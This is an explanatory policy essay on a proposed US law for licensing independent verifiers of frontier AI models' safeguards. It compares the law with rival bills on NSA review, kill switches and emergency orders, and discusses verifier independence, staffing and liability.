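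An organisation that wanted a verifier's licence would have to show the under secretary that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods up to date. The under secretary could revoke the licence if the organisation lost its independence, ignored its plan or used obsolete methods. The organisation could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice.

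The verifier would apply a broad standard, under which a company's measures are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and sees a 1% chance that it will cause $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is 0.01 × $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so the model would pass on a simple calculation. At a 6% chance, the expected damage would be $60 billion and the model would fail.

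Nobody can estimate such chances precisely, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether the figure was 1% or 6%. The bill doesn't require this calculation, but it doesn't contain a more precise one either. It also doesn't address whether a benefit to a company's customers can make up for a danger to people who never use the model. A private organisation would in effect be making a political judgement about how much risk the public should bear.

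The verifier would have access to staff, systems and unredacted documents, and would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, so the company could not veto or soften it first, as Anthropic had the right to do with some of METR's voluntary reviews. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to give its opinion of the explanation.

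The public would see a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. If the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought the company had redacted too much, the under secretary would have to review the redactions. This would fill a gap in SB 53, because officials could get the full report and someone could overrule a redaction. The virologist still couldn't start a review herself, and she couldn't use the Freedom of Information Act because the reports would be exempt.

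Verifiers would not choose a model's users, and they couldn't stop its release. If a verifier found that Anthropic had vetted its cyber customers badly, it could recommend better vetting, but it couldn't order Anthropic to admit a small hospital or reject a bank. The bill sets no direct penalty for ignoring a recommendation, although later regulations could require corrective action in some circumstances. If a verifier thought a failure posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

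One clause could even make restricted releases less transparent. A developer that deployed a model under confidentiality terms for security reasons could send its report to the under secretary and postpone publication until a wider release. Anthropic's first contracts with partners might have qualified Claude Mythos Preview for this delay, and the public would then have had no right to the system card.

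### Emergency orders and the courts

The Commerce Secretary would have more power over users than the verifiers would. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary could suspend it or restrict its use by "particular persons or categories of persons". The secretary could, for example, let power companies keep using a model to find flaws in their own systems while barring everyone else.

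The secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The company would get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would require a written finding with reasons. It would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on the current facts. Every order would have to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the restriction, which Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June did not do.

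A company could ask for a hearing within ten days of a provisional order and would get a decision within 30 days of asking. The secretary would have to justify the order and show the company all the information behind it. But the secretary, or an officer the secretary picked, would also run the hearing.

Courts could review only final orders, except when a company claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. A federal court in Washington would hear the case and could cancel an order that was arbitrary or unlawful. The controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lasted 18 days. The bill would have given Anthropic reasons and a hearing, but a provisional order of that length would have ended before a court could consider whether the facts supported it.

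The secretary would publish final orders, explain any redactions, and send every order to Congress within three days. The bill also bars other federal officials, including the president, from restricting a leading model by any other means because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would prevent some uses of export controls like those in June, but it might not prevent all of them, because an administration could cite a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign army.

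### Rival bills and Anthropic's draft

Representative Josh Gottheimer, who had criticised Anthropic's contracts with its Glasswing partners, wants a government agency to review AI models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which he introduced on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a powerful model before releasing or substantially changing it. The agency would have 30 days to look for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30 days.

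Under Gottheimer's bill, a company could generally release the model only after acting on the NSA's recommendations, or if the government missed its deadline. The deadline protects companies from endless delay, but a dangerous model could get through because an overworked agency ran out of time. Gottheimer argues that outside testers are useful to developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He has a point about classified threats, although the NSA's work would be harder for outsiders to check than a verifier's published report.

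Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. The Next Web reported that under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill in Congress. A court hearing would have protected Anthropic in June, but could delay the government's response in a real emergency. Dropping the licence requirement would bring in more evaluators but remove the check on their competence.

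Other proposals also rely on government departments. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* covers the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* adds that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown.

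| Proposal | Who assesses the model or its safeguards | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers, at least every six months | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, before release | NSA in most cases, if it meets its deadline |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators without a licence | A court, at the government's request |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy, before release | The developer can't release the model without submitting it for testing |
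| AI Kill Switch Act | No routine assessment in the reported provisions | Department of Homeland Security |

None of these has become law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the July version would override parts of state laws such as California's and Illinois's. The new version would override only less strict state laws. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which probably helps Trahan, but she would have to reintroduce the bill after the current Congress ends in January.

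### Whether verifiers would stay independent

A very large developer would choose its own verifier and presumably pay it. A verifier with only a few possible customers might hesitate to upset one of them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks selling mortgage bonds chose and paid the credit rating agencies, which gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed. Amuse on X, a conservative newsletter, warns that AI developers could likewise shop for an agreeable evaluator.

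The bill's provisions on conflicts of interest are more precise for auditors than for verifiers. An auditor and a developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result of the audit. For verifiers, the under secretary would write the rules, which must cover funding and the independence of staff and leaders. METR takes no money from AI companies, so it might have to abandon that policy or work unpaid to become a verifier.

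Fathom, a group that supports the bill, expects the threat of losing a licence to keep competing verifiers honest. That threat works well when failures are common enough to count. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could look as good as a careful one for a long time. Suppose one verifier approved safeguards that left a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, and another approved safeguards that left a 0.1% chance. The first would have about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of going ten years without a catastrophe and the second about 99%, so both would probably have clean records.

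Officials would need other evidence. The under secretary could order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings, and incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face could expose weak safeguards before anyone died. Congress could go further by charging all very large developers a fee and having the under secretary assign the verifiers. A company then couldn't choose a lenient verifier or threaten to replace a strict one. The bill already charges large developers a fee to pay for their registration.

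Working closely with a company can also make an evaluator less critical. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly committed to a similar arrangement. Evaluators who work in the company's offices will see more than those who visit for six days, but they may also start to think like colleagues. Rotating them every few years would reduce this risk, but it would also remove people who know the company's systems well.

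Companies might also try to influence the officials who license the verifiers. Amuse on X cites a report that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing parts of the FRONTIER Act, and worries that established firms favour rules that smaller rivals can't afford. The tiers address much of this concern, since a small company would not need a verifier. Political pressure may be the greater danger, because the Commerce Secretary would appoint the under secretary and could issue emergency orders against the under secretary's advice. A president who wanted to punish a company could therefore still do a lot through the secretary.

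### Too few verifiers and too little time

Verifiers would need people who understand the leading models, biological weapons and computer security, and AI companies want to hire many of the same people. OpenAI's plan for a national law also relies on outside audits, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that some of the methods the auditors would use don't exist yet. That problem is more basic than hiring, and a licence can't fix it, though steady demand for assessments might pay for the research.

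Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would not need a verifier's approval before releasing a model, so a shortage of verifiers would be more likely to delay oversight than releases. Amuse on X's comparison of a shortage to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months therefore doesn't quite fit. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have to hire a verifier starting a year after officials licensed the first one with room for a client. If officials took the full 180 days, assessments would start at least 18 months after the bill became law.

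The bill would make better use of the available expertise by letting verifiers subcontract parts of their work, such as testing for biological risks, while remaining responsible for the result. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether there were enough verifiers. Amuse on X also recommends that verifiers publish their waiting times and that Congress consider letting developers take valid test results from one verifier to another. Both ideas would help a company leave a slow or bad verifier without repeating months of work.

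Even with enough staff, a report every six months could miss a lot. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 by September. A verifier would have to file an extra report within seven days of concluding that an earlier finding no longer held, but it would first have to notice the change. Gottheimer's proposed review before each release would avoid this gap, but the NSA would then have to review every important model on a tight deadline.

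### Who pays when a verifier is wrong

The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. The exception covers deaths and serious injuries caused by a verifier's deliberate misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If nobody was physically hurt, a hospital that lost $50 million in a cyberattack could not sue the verifier for carelessly approving the model's safeguards, or even for lying about them. The June draft had a similar protection, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

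But without some protection, there might be no verifiers. A single claim for $1 billion would be about 14 times METR's recent funding commitments. Large accounting firms could survive bigger claims, but they have less experience with dangerous AI. The immunity doesn't cover developers, so victims could still sue the company that built the model if other laws allowed it.

To keep verifiers in business without excusing carelessness, Congress could cap what a verifier owes for negligence, for example at five times its fee for the assessment, and require it to carry insurance for that amount. Insurers would then have a reason to check a verifier's methods, and could charge higher premiums to one that approved everything.
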